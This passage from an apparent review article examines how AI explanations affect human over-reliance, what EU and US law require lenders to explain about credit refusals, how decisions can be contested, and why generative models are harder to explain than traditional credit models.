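The step-by-step group beat the short-answer group by 7.2 points, a large effect for experienced doctors. But GPT-4 also made more correct diagnoses when it reasoned step by step, so part of the gain may come from better advice rather than the explanation. The advantage over short answers was also less certain after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade-press summary, the list of five made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors often reason with such lists.

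The models in these two trials, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are much less capable than those of late 2026. As models become more accurate, following their advice more often will improve more decisions. But people will also see fewer errors and may find it harder to stay alert for the ones that remain.

### Why confidence can rise without accuracy

An explanation gives reasons for the model's output whether or not the output is right. Suppose two loan applicants both have high debt and several missed payments, but only one would default. The loan officer sees the same reasons for refusing both. Those reasons may make the officer more confident, but they can't show which applicant would default. To work that out, the officer needs information the model lacks, or a sign that some of its information is wrong.

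Explanations can also change how responsible people feel. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 online participants to judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000. About half saw SHAP explanations with the AI's recommendations. The model was right 98% of the time, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to produce clear errors. They counted how often people switched from a correct judgement to a wrong recommendation, or from a wrong judgement to a correct one.

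Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent were directly less likely to switch to a wrong answer, but they also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes went with more switches to wrong answers. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on switches to right answers. They measured attitudes with a questionnaire after the task, so the results don't prove that trust or a shift in responsibility caused the mistakes. That is still a plausible reason why an explanation can both help people think and make them less careful.

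The published version of the medical review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reports that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in effective systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, as good explanations should. But clinicians often could not reliably tell which individual recommendations were right, which is what they have to judge when treating a patient.

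### Designs that have helped

Having people decide before they see the model's output can keep them alert. In the third apartment experiment, participants first estimated every price on their own. Those who then saw the formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than similar participants in the first two experiments, though other differences between the experiments could have contributed.

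The fourth experiment provides firmer evidence for a different design, in which some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment had an unusual layout. Among participants who didn't see the note, those who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the model, but the note essentially eliminated this disadvantage. A bank could similarly flag applicants who are unlike those in the model's training data, because the model's scores are less reliable for them.

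*Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises several other findings. Designs that make people stop and think can reduce over-reliance, although people rate them less favourably. People also over-rely less when checking the output is more worthwhile. With language models, links to sources help people reject wrong answers, and questions that prompt them to reason about an answer help them notice flawed claims. However, people who see sources or explanations are less willing to ask follow-up questions.

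The form of an explanation can also matter. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and online participants on decisions about tutoring. Wrong AI suggestions misled people in every format. Adding written reasoning made the problem significantly worse, while highlighting the relevant text did not. Highlights may do less harm because they direct people to the evidence without giving them an argument for a conclusion.

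These findings suggest asking the loan officer for a provisional decision first, then showing the score with links to the records behind it. An officer who opens the missed-payment records and sees someone else's date of birth has a good reason to reject the score. A chart showing only that missed payments lowered the score by 0.20 would not reveal the error.

People might also learn from experience when to trust a model. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research on people working with AI should pay much more attention to learning. Feedback alone may not be enough, at least in the short run. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, participants found out after each of 20 decisions whether they had been right, and the explanations still didn't make them more accurate.

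### Can developers write explanations that people understand?

Most of these designs require developers to think about the person using the system, but many developers have little training in this. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* gives the example of a credit applicant without technical knowledge who is given a SHAP explanation as the reason for being refused. Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested whether written policies would lead developers to do better.

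In one study, 194 graduate students received an AI model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs and had to explain both the model in general and individual results. Most had worked or interned in data science or software engineering. The students had studied methods such as LIME and anchors, and the task was meant to take about eight hours.

In the first experiment, 124 students received a policy based on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Some got one sentence requiring clear, plain-language explanations, and others also got a detailed list of requirements. Some versions gave human-AI collaboration as the policy's purpose, some gave human dignity, and some gave no purpose. Neither the level of detail nor the stated purpose made much difference. Few students named the organisation responsible for the device, although the first sentence of every version required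 it.

In the second experiment, the other 70 students got the detailed policy and knew that their grade depended on following it. They met almost every requirement more often, including describing the limits of the system. But only 20% reported the personal data behind a result, and 47.1% explained how to report misuse or harm.

Grading did little to make the explanations easier to understand. Across both experiments, the researchers judged that 88% of the explanations probably required expertise in machine learning. In the first experiment, 98% of the explanations of individual results highlighted parts of the eye image, often without describing what the highlights meant. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Only four explanations of individual results met the policy's US eighth-grade reading level (about age 13 or 14).

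Many students had described the model without considering how nurses or patients would use its results. Grading made this less common, especially in the general explanations, probably because the policy required students to write about possible harms and how to deal with them.

The researchers rated the explanations themselves rather than testing them on nurses or patients. The students also had no clinicians to consult, whereas a company's developers might. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a policy document can't replace training and expert help than that professional teams would do equally badly.

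A few students wrote explanations that seemed suitable for patients. One described what the scan had found, warned that the condition could cause blindness, and told the patient to see an eye specialist urgently. But even these explanations gave much more information than the clinicians advising Nahar and colleagues wanted, such as instructions for reading a highlighted image. In the team's other research, people who would use or be affected by such systems also tended not to want technical detail. They cared more about whether a model was involved, what data it used and whether a third party had audited it.

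## What explanation does the law require, and does it let a person challenge a decision?

In the European Union and the United States, people refused credit often have a legal right to know why. In EU law, the main purpose of this right is to help people contest the decision. But an explanation can satisfy the law and still not give them the evidence they need to get the decision reversed, partly because another company may hold that evidence.

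### CK and the €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company argued that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to say more than it already had. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit.

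An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, even though the company had added nothing to its explanation since. CK went to court again, and the court appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give her. The expert said this included her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide scores calculated with the same rule over a period of about a year, so that CK could check the explanation.

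The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much of this the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so the company can't just hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. The model's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

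The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, so a merely plausible one would not be enough. The Court added that if the assessment behind the refusal did differ from the good score CK had seen, the company would have to explain the difference.

CK may still be unable to check whether the explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked whether she was entitled to enough information to do so, and the Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. As a partial substitute, the Court's ruling on trade secrets allows someone independent to examine the formula even if CK never sees it. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but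 the Court ruled that a country can't decide the outcome in advance.

### Three European rights to an explanation

The GDPR is one of three EU laws that could entitle a loan applicant to an explanation. The other two are the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 |
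|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision with such effects, based on the output of a listed high-risk system, that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data |
| Who owes the explanation | The controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) | The deployer (the organisation using the system) | The lender |
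| Content | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences for the person | The role of the AI system in the decision, and the decision's main elements | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision |
| Position in December 2026 | In application since May 2018 | Formally in application since 2 August 2026, but probably with little effect yet | National laws had to apply it from 20 November 2026 |

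In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if another company relies heavily on it. The GDPR's rules can therefore apply even if a bank says that a loan officer made the final decision. The Consumer Credit Directive applies even if only part of the assessment was automated. It lets applicants give their own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. Countries implement the directive through their own laws, so the exact procedure varies.

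The position under the AI Act is harder to establish. The Act was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU changed the timetable with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). For uses such as employment and access to essential services, the rules on classifying high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems and the duties of their providers now apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the postponed uses.

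Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, and the EU did not postpone it. However, the July regulation also changed the rule for existing systems. If a high-risk system is on the market or in use before the postponed rules start to apply, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. For credit models, that date is in December 2027. Read literally, the rule therefore exempts a bank from Article 86 for any credit model it is using in December 2026, until it significantly changes the model's design after the December 2027 date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

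A court might read the rule more narrowly, because it would be odd to leave Article 86 in force but exempt every system it could cover. Until that is settled, a refused applicant can more safely base a request on the GDPR and national consumer credit laws. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It is likely to matter most outside lending, for example when a caseworker uses a model's output to decide on a benefit claim and the decision is not automated enough for the GDPR's right to an explanation to apply.

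### Specific reasons in the United States

US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether or not they use a model. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle the applicant to a statement of the specific, principal reasons. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Under the rule's official commentary, the lender must describe factors it actually considered but need not explain how or why each one counted against the applicant. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, according to the commentary.

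In the loan example, the bank's US letter could list "level of debt" and "missed payments". This resembles a short feature attribution without the numbers, and it would not tell the applicant which change could be enough to get the loan. The Court of Justice's suggestion is closer to a counterfactual.

The commentary also allows different methods of choosing the reasons. For example, a lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. These comparisons can produce different principal reasons, just as different reference groups can change a SHAP explanation. A letter based on either comparison could be accurate and comply with the law.

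In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer lending, published a circular on complex algorithms. The bureau said lenders could not excuse a failure to give specific reasons by saying their model was too complicated to understand. It also said lenders using post hoc explanations had to be able to check that these were accurate. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents as part of a wider retreat from guidance, so it is uncertain how much weight the circular still carries. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the circular.

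An applicant who receives these reasons has no general right to have a person reconsider the application. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets the applicant get a free copy and dispute errors in it. An applicant who recognises that the missed payments belong to someone else can dispute the error, but will still have to ask the lender to look at the application again.

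### Getting a decision reversed

A refused applicant can seek recourse, which means changing their circumstances to get a different decision later, or contest the decision as wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that the two require different relationships with the lender. An applicant seeking recourse accepts the refusal and wants useful advice, while one contesting it suspects a mistake that the lender may have reasons to hide.

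Explanations were supposed to help with both. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the standard methods do little for contestability. They judge a decision by the lender's own standard, which in the loan example is to approve an applicant if

P(repays | x) > τ

where x is the applicant's true details and τ is the cut-off. The lender doesn't know this probability, so it uses a model's estimate, and it may have recorded some of the details wrongly. Both can lead to a decision that the lender's own standard would not support. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of contestability, from strongest to weakest.

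| Level | What it means for a refused applicant | Grounds for reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The applicant would in fact have repaid | Yes |
| Epistemic contestability | Given the applicant's true details, the probability of repayment was above the cut-off | Yes |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision for some set of details close to the applicant's | No |
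| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for some set of details close to the applicant's | No |

A lender's refusal can be reasonable on the evidence even if the applicant would have repaid the loan. An applicant with terrible finances might win the lottery, for example, but the lender could not have known that. Since nobody can know when the decision is made whether an applicant will repay, applicants usually have to argue about the evidence.

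### Why a strange explanation doesn't prove a wrong decision

People often judge an explanation by common-sense expectations, such as that two nearly identical applicants should get the same decision. If a counterfactual shows that a tiny change would have reversed a refusal, there seems to have been a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if this expectation is correct, at least one decision among similar cases must be wrong, but it may not be the applicant's.

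Their counterexample uses a single feature x between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment is x, and the cut-off is 0.5. The model estimates this probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. Suppose an applicant has x = 0.20 and the counterfactual is x = 0.26.

| | True probability | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant, x = 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
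| Counterfactual, x = 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |

The model would wrongly approve a loan for someone almost identical to the applicant. The applicant could fairly complain about this, but correcting the mistake would mean refusing both people, so the complaint gives the lender no reason to approve this applicant.

LIME can mislead in the same way. For someone with x = 0.60, LIME would correctly show that a higher x lowers the model's estimate, although a higher x should raise it. The model correctly approves this person even though its estimate is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues construct a similar case for anchors.

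They also found an example in the German credit data. One refused applicant had asked to borrow 1,344, and the model would have approved a request for 1,382, even though asking for more money should not make a loan safer. However, this was the closest counterfactual they found among all the refused applicants, and the model was a deliberately overgrown decision tree with an accuracy of only 68%. Approving everyone would be slightly more accurate, because 70% of applicants in these data are good risks.

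This example shows that the model is bad, but not whether this applicant would repay. A lender that discovered such behaviour would still have good reason to look at the application again. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that nearby errors can be a starting point for contesting a decision, but rightly deny that such errors are enough to reverse it.

### Evidence that can support a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could persuade a lender, by its own standard, to reverse a decision. One is proof that the applicant's recorded data are wrong. If the model approves the corrected application, the lender can hardly defend the refusal without doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see their data and run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

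Correcting an error doesn't always change the decision. If the loan applicant's missed payments belong to someone else, removing them still leaves the score below the cut-off, but if the recorded debt includes a large loan that the applicant has already paid off, correcting it could reverse the decision. The applicant would need to see the data to find the mistake, and then run the model on the corrected data to find out whether the decision changes.

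Another kind of evidence comes from predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models disagree about the same person. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 30 of them would approve the applicant while 70 would refuse. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong. In general,

P(a randomly chosen model is wrong about this person) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

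A bank that picked one of these models without a good reason for preferring it therefore took at least a 30% risk of deciding wrongly. If refusing is correct, the 30 models that would approve are wrong, so the 30% is not the chance that the refusal itself is wrong. The disagreement seems a strong reason for a human review, but reversing the decision also requires a view on who should get the benefit of the doubt. Freiesleben and colleagues add that the models should be a random sample, chosen without looking at the applicant's data. Otherwise a lender could select models that agree with its decision.

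The third kind is overruling evidence, meaning relevant facts that the model doesn't take into account. A student accused of cheating by a detection program might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The loan applicant might show that a faulty direct debit caused the missed payments. The recorded data are correct, but the additional fact changes what they imply about the person.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that more evidence never increases an ideal model's average number of mistakes. The proof counts wrong approvals and wrong refusals equally, so it fits a cut-off of 0.5. With a different cut-off, more evidence could slightly increase the number of mistakes while reducing their total cost, which is what a lender should care about. In practice, the lender has no model for a letter about a faulty direct debit, so someone has to read it and judge how much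 it matters.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people access to all this evidence. The right to express a point of view could include presenting new facts, and the right to an explanation could include running the model on other inputs and learning how much similar models disagree. This is a possible reading of the law, but the Court of Justice did not go that far in CK's case. Telling CK how different data would have changed her result requires less than letting her choose which changes to test.

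Lenders could object that training many models is expensive and that outside queries might reveal how a proprietary model works. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation can't help people contest its decisions, perhaps it should not automate them. That argument is persuasive for a large lender, but most of the benefit might come from the cheapest measure, showing every refused applicant the data the lender used.

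### The best case for counterfactuals

Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because they set a lower standard. They say information helps a person contest a decision if it reveals a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it doesn't prove the decision should be reversed. They also consider whether the decision was lawful and fair, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside.

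A counterfactual is most useful for challenging a decision when it changes only a feature the law forbids using. If a job applicant learns that the model would have offered them an interview had they been white, that is strong evidence of discrimination. The applicant doesn't have to show that they would have been good at the job. The evidence is still strong even if another change, such as an extra year of experience, would also have got them the interview and counts as a smaller change.

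Companies rarely have a reason to volunteer information that would help someone contest a decision. A letter written to help people reapply is unlikely to include it, because a counterfactual meant for recourse should involve something the person can change, while those that reveal discrimination usually involve features the person can't change, such as race, sex or age. A company could also choose to send harmless counterfactuals, even if it knew of others that would cause it trouble.

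Testing one forbidden feature at a time can miss discrimination. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still reject an applicant if only their race were changed to white or only their gender to male, but would not reject them if both were changed. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to test. And if the model doesn't use race as an input, no counterfactual can change race directly, even if a postcode acts as a proxy for it.

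Challenging other decisions requires more knowledge than a counterfactual provides. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after automated personality tests. A counterfactual could confirm that Behm would have got an interview with a better test result. He would also have to show that the disorder had affected the result and was barely relevant to the job. Reports from previous jobs could help him do this, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not have any.

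In an invented example, a model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that eating meat would lower the risk. The model has probably learned that vegans often get too little iron. This patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that can leave the body with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply. The counterfactual helps by showing which pattern to question, but only someone who knew about the connection with iron would recognise the problem.

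Counterfactuals are an inefficient tool for finding errors in the data. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage and says it would have approved the application if the applicant's debt-to-income ratio had been below a certain level. An applicant whose ratio is already below that level will realise that the bank's records are wrong. But if the bank had sent a counterfactual about savings instead, the applicant would have learned nothing about the error. Huang and Grote conclude that it would be easier to let applicants check their records. In the EU, the opening words of Article 15(1) give applicants the right to do this, separately from the right to an explanation.

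Huang and Grote propose making counterfactuals more useful for contesting decisions by letting people choose their own questions and query the model several times. There would have to be a limit on queries, since too many answers could reveal personal data or let someone copy the model. A caseworker could help people decide which questions to ask. This would cost much more than sending everyone an automatically generated counterfactual. Huang and Grote warn against treating such a counterfactual as a cheap solution on its own.

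### When the vendor holds the evidence

Even a lender that wants to explain a refusal may not have the information to do so. In CK's case, the phone operator refused CK, but Dun & Bradstreet had calculated the score and knew how it had done so. The GDPR gave CK a right to an explanation directly from Dun & Bradstreet. The Consumer Credit Directive, Article 86 of the AI Act and the US rules on credit refusals instead put the duty to explain on the organisation that uses the model. This is convenient for applicants, who may never have heard of the vendor, but that organisation may be unable to explain the decision.

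If a bank buys its credit model from a vendor, the evidence for contesting a refusal is likely to be spread out as follows.

| Evidence | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|
| The applicant's recorded data | The bank, and any credit agency that supplied them |
| The cut-off | The bank |
| The model's output for corrected data | The vendor, unless the bank can run the model itself |
| The predictions of equally accurate models | The vendor, if anyone has trained such models |
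| Relevant facts that the model leaves out | The applicant |

The AI Act is meant to reduce this problem. According to the deployers' guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the vendor doesn't answer requests from affected people, but Article 13 requires the vendor to give the deployer the information needed for an explanation. However, the EU has postponed Article 13 to December 2027 for credit models. Even if a court decided that Article 86 already applied in full, the bank would owe explanations for a year before the vendor had to help under the Act.

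General instructions would not be enough to contest an individual decision. They might explain that high debt usually lowers the score, but not what score this applicant would get after the bank corrected an error. To calculate that score, the bank needs access to the version of the model that made the original assessment. It could require this access in its contract with the vendor, along with a deadline for answering queries about disputed cases. Without such terms, the bank may have nothing to tell the applicant except what the vendor sent with the score, which could be a few standard reasons that nobody at the bank can check.

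## Why are generative models judged less explainable than traditional ones?

Banks and regulators usually judge generative models less explainable mainly because the methods that explain a credit score work badly on a model that reads a file and writes an answer. Running its own large language model would therefore help a bank much less than running its own credit model, which can end its dependence on a vendor's explanations. The judgement is broadly right, but some of the reasons for it concern what vendors disclose or how a bank uses the model, and those can apply to traditional models too.

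### One applicant, two models

Suppose the bank assesses the loan applicant twice. The additive model gives a score of 0.10 both times, and anyone with the formula can repeat the calculation ten years later and get the same result.

For the other assessment, the bank gives a language model the applicant's whole file, about 2,000 words (the application form, several bank statements and a letter), and asks whether to lend. The model writes a 500-token answer that recommends refusal and mentions missed payments. That may not be the real reason for the recommendation, so the bank would want to check it with the methods it uses on credit models.

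### A file has no short list of features

With the additive model's two features, an attribution method has only four combinations to run. If each word in the file counts as a feature, the number of combinations has 603 digits. A cheaper method, called leave-one-out, removes one word at a time:

importance of word i = P(answer given the whole file) − P(answer given the file without word i)

Leave-one-out takes 2,001 runs, one on the whole file and one with each word removed. But it can miss important information that the file repeats, as when both the letter and the statements mention the missed payments. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* gives an example of two cues that support the same prediction. Removing one lowers the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. If removing the other cue lowers the log-odds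 by the same amount, the probability falls to 0.750. Leave-one-out would give each cue an importance of about 0.05, although removing both lowers the probability by 0.24.

SHAP software can work with log-odds instead of probabilities. In the paper's tests, using log-odds brought no consistent benefit on natural text. On rules the researcher had planted, log-odds did better than probabilities when either of two cues was enough for the prediction, and worse when the prediction needed both.

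It is also unclear what to remove. Language models process tokens, and a blood pressure reading such as "68/40" may be split into several, so an attribution for one token can be meaningless to a doctor. Whole words are easier to read, but deleting them can produce text unlike anything in the training data. Deleting "never" from "never late with the rent" also reverses the fact about the applicant instead of removing it.

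Counterfactual explanations are also harder to produce for generative models that read text. For a traditional credit model, software can compare a change in debt with how much people's debts usually differ. Text has no such scale, since changing one word may alter nothing or reverse the meaning of a letter. The applicant's debt may also appear in three documents, and changing it in only one makes the file inconsistent.

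### A written answer is not a score

SHAP divides the difference between two numbers among the inputs, so it can't be applied directly to a written recommendation. The System 1 paper describes one workaround, TokenSHAP, which hides parts of the input, generates a new answer each time and measures how similar it is to the original. This shows which parts of the input affect the text, but it may not show which parts affect the decision, because two refusals can use very different words, while "refuse the loan" and "do not refuse the loan" are worded almost identically.

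Generating text also makes each run expensive. At 500 tokens per answer, 2,001 runs would produce about a million tokens to explain one refusal.

Each token also depends on the tokens before it. If the model happens to write early on that the missed payments look like a bank's mistake, it becomes more likely to recommend approval at the end. The recommendation then depends partly on the file and partly on text the model has just generated, so the bank would have to explain that text as well.

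### The same file can get different answers

The bank can find out how a lower debt would change the additive model's output by running it once more. But suppose the language model picks its tokens at random and recommends approval in 30% of runs. If the bank lowers the debt and the model then recommends approval, the cause may be the lower debt or chance. The bank would need about 700 runs of each version of the file for a rise from 30% to 35% to be twice its standard error.

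The bank can avoid most of this variation by setting the software to always choose the most probable token. Vendor-hosted models may still vary a little from run to run. The setting also hides close calls, because a model that would refuse the applicant in 51% of runs might now do so every time.

Even with fixed sampling, a language model's answer can change with the wording of the prompt or the order of the options. The System 1 paper found that, on some models, asking several questions in one request changed the answers. An explanation of the refusal therefore applies to the applicant's file combined with the bank's exact instructions, and an applicant with the same finances who wrote a different letter might get a different result.

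### Size, training data and versions

A model with 70 billion parameters that uses each of them once per token performs 35 trillion multiplications to write a 500-token answer. Nobody can follow that calculation the way a loan officer can follow the additive model's. LIME and SHAP don't use the parameters, so size doesn't prevent their use, but it does make each run of the model slower and more expensive. Size also leaves the bank dependent on such methods unless researchers can make sense of the model's internal activity.

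A bank that has a model's training data can check what the model has learned. If the debt curve drops sharply at £15,000, the bank can look up past loans around that point and see whether many borrowers defaulted or the data contain an error. It can also pick reference applicants for SHAP from the same records. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that firms may never know how the language models they use were trained, or on what data. Even when a developer publishes the parameters, the model's limits and future behaviour remain hard to assess. A bank that tests a language model on public credit data can't be sure that the answers weren't in the model's training data.

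Many banks use language models through a vendor's interface because they can't afford to develop their own. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant in March, the vendor replaces the model in May, and the applicant complains in June. Rerunning the application would show what the new model does, which may have little to do with the refusal. Some rules require banks to follow a set process when they change a model, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a change to an AI model. They also cite a UK survey in which half of the responding financial firms only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

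### Agents add steps to explain

An agent is a generative model that carries out a task in several steps, often using tools such as search engines and databases. A lending agent might fetch a credit report, look up the applicant's employer, calculate what the applicant can afford and write a summary, which another model uses to make a recommendation.

An attribution for the last step would show which parts of the summary mattered, but not why the summary left out the applicant's letter about a faulty direct debit. Testing a change is also harder, because a lower debt might lead the agent to use different tools, and the bank would then be comparing two different processes. Small variations also accumulate. If each of ten steps gives the same result on 95% of reruns, independently of the others, the whole chain repeats exactly only about 60% of the time.

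### What bank regulators have done

Rules on model risk usually set stricter requirements for riskier models, and a lack of explainability can raise a model's risk rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues remark that this makes explainability more relevant for the models that lack it. Their September 2025 paper suggests that regulators could allow a complex model that falls somewhat short of their explainability standards if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. The bank would need safeguards such as frequent tests for consistent outputs, human oversight and an automatic mechanism to halt the model in extreme situations.

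This exception is for models with a limited explainability gap, so a language model that reads whole files to decide on loans probably wouldn't qualify. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that a lack of explainability may restrict language models to low-risk activities.

In April 2026, the three US federal bank regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from their revised guidance on model risk. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, gives the reason that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Because that reason is about novelty, the exclusion is weak evidence that US regulators consider the models impossible to explain. A bank may still use a language model for lending, and it must still give applicants specific reasons.

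The new guidance isn't enforceable, even for the models it covers. The bulletin also withdrew a 2021 handbook. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the handbook required a judgement on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use.

The regulators promised to publish a request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI "in the near future". CRA's consultancy note *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned on 9 July, and the regulators do not appear to have issued it by early December.

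State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In the meantime, their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use when inspecting AI, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. In November the OCC followed with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners named after the US government's new term for AI. It mainly concerns generative and agentic models, and it covers uses including credit decisions.

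Under this framework, the OCC suggests classifying risk by the consequences of a failure, how much the system can do by itself and how closely people oversee it. A simple agent that can make payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists explainability as one factor among several and notes that the framework sets no requirements for banks.

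Canada seems likely to require more. The 2023 draft of its guideline E-23 on model risk said that a model should be explainable in terms of how it arrived at an outcome, and that validators should make sure the people concerned could understand it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think it could be hard for deep neural networks to meet such a requirement if regulators read it strictly. In July 2026, Friesen reported in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions.

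### Which problems come from the technology?

Neural networks that only classify text have some of the same problems. BERT, which was widely used before large language models, also reads words and has 110 million parameters, but it returns a fixed probability for each possible label. A bank can restrict a language model to the same kind of output by allowing only "approve", "refuse" and "refer to a person", then run LIME or SHAP directly on the probabilities. The System 1 paper audited seven models that return a probability for each allowed answer and generate no text.

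| Reason for the judgement | Where the problem comes from | Does BERT share it? | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No short list of features | Technology | Yes | Extracting named facts and scoring those |
| Written answers | How the bank uses the model | No | Allowing only fixed answers |
| Random sampling | How the bank uses the model | No | Always taking the most probable token |
| Sensitivity to wording | Technology | Yes, to the wording of the file | Testing several wordings |
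| Billions of parameters | Technology | Partly, with millions | Smaller models or better internal analysis |
| Undisclosed training data | Access | Only if the developer withholds them | Disclosure by the developer |
| Changes by the vendor | Access | Only if a vendor hosts it | Keeping a copy of each version |
| Chains of steps and tools | How the bank uses the model | No | Fewer steps, in a fixed order, with full records |

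The access problems would disappear if the bank ran its own copy of a language model whose developer had published the training data, but the bank still couldn't follow the calculation or name the features the model used. By contrast, secrecy may be the only obstacle to reading COMPAS.

### Are explanations of language models less stable?

*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. The study compared BERT and a similar classifier, RoBERTa, with four language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters at classifying short film reviews, long film reviews and news articles. The researchers used leave-one-out to find the most important word in each text, then made small edits and checked whether a different word became the most important, making 64,800 comparisons in all.

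| | BERT and RoBERTa | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Top word changed, all edits | 47.0% | 12.5% |
| Top word changed after deleting words | 83.4% | 19.8% |
| Top word changed after shuffling words | 69.2% | 22.1% |
| Top word changed after using synonyms, or translating into German and back | About 3% | About 2% |
| Prediction stayed the same | 99–100% | 96–99% |

Explanations were more stable for larger language models, with the top word changing in 8.3% of cases at 70 billion parameters and 14.9% at 7 to 8 billion. This is good evidence against the idea that explanations become less stable as models grow. But even the smallest language model was more than 50 times the size of the classifiers, so the study can't separate the effect of size from that of model type. The researchers made the language models choose from fixed labels and always take the most probable one, which removed the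 problems of written answers and random sampling.

Zhang and colleagues stress that an explanation can be stable and still misleading. Their way of handling ties could produce such explanations. If a model is so confident that removing any one word leaves its probability unchanged, all the words tie, and the method selects the leftmost one. It would probably select the leftmost word again after an edit, so the explanation would count as stable although it contained no information. The researchers found similar results when they looked at the top five words, and when they counted only cases in which the prediction stayed the same, but neither check rules out this problem.

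The language models also changed their predictions slightly more often than the classifiers. A typing error that changed the decision would probably bother a refused applicant more than one that changed only the stated reason.

### Is it enough to match a human decision-maker?

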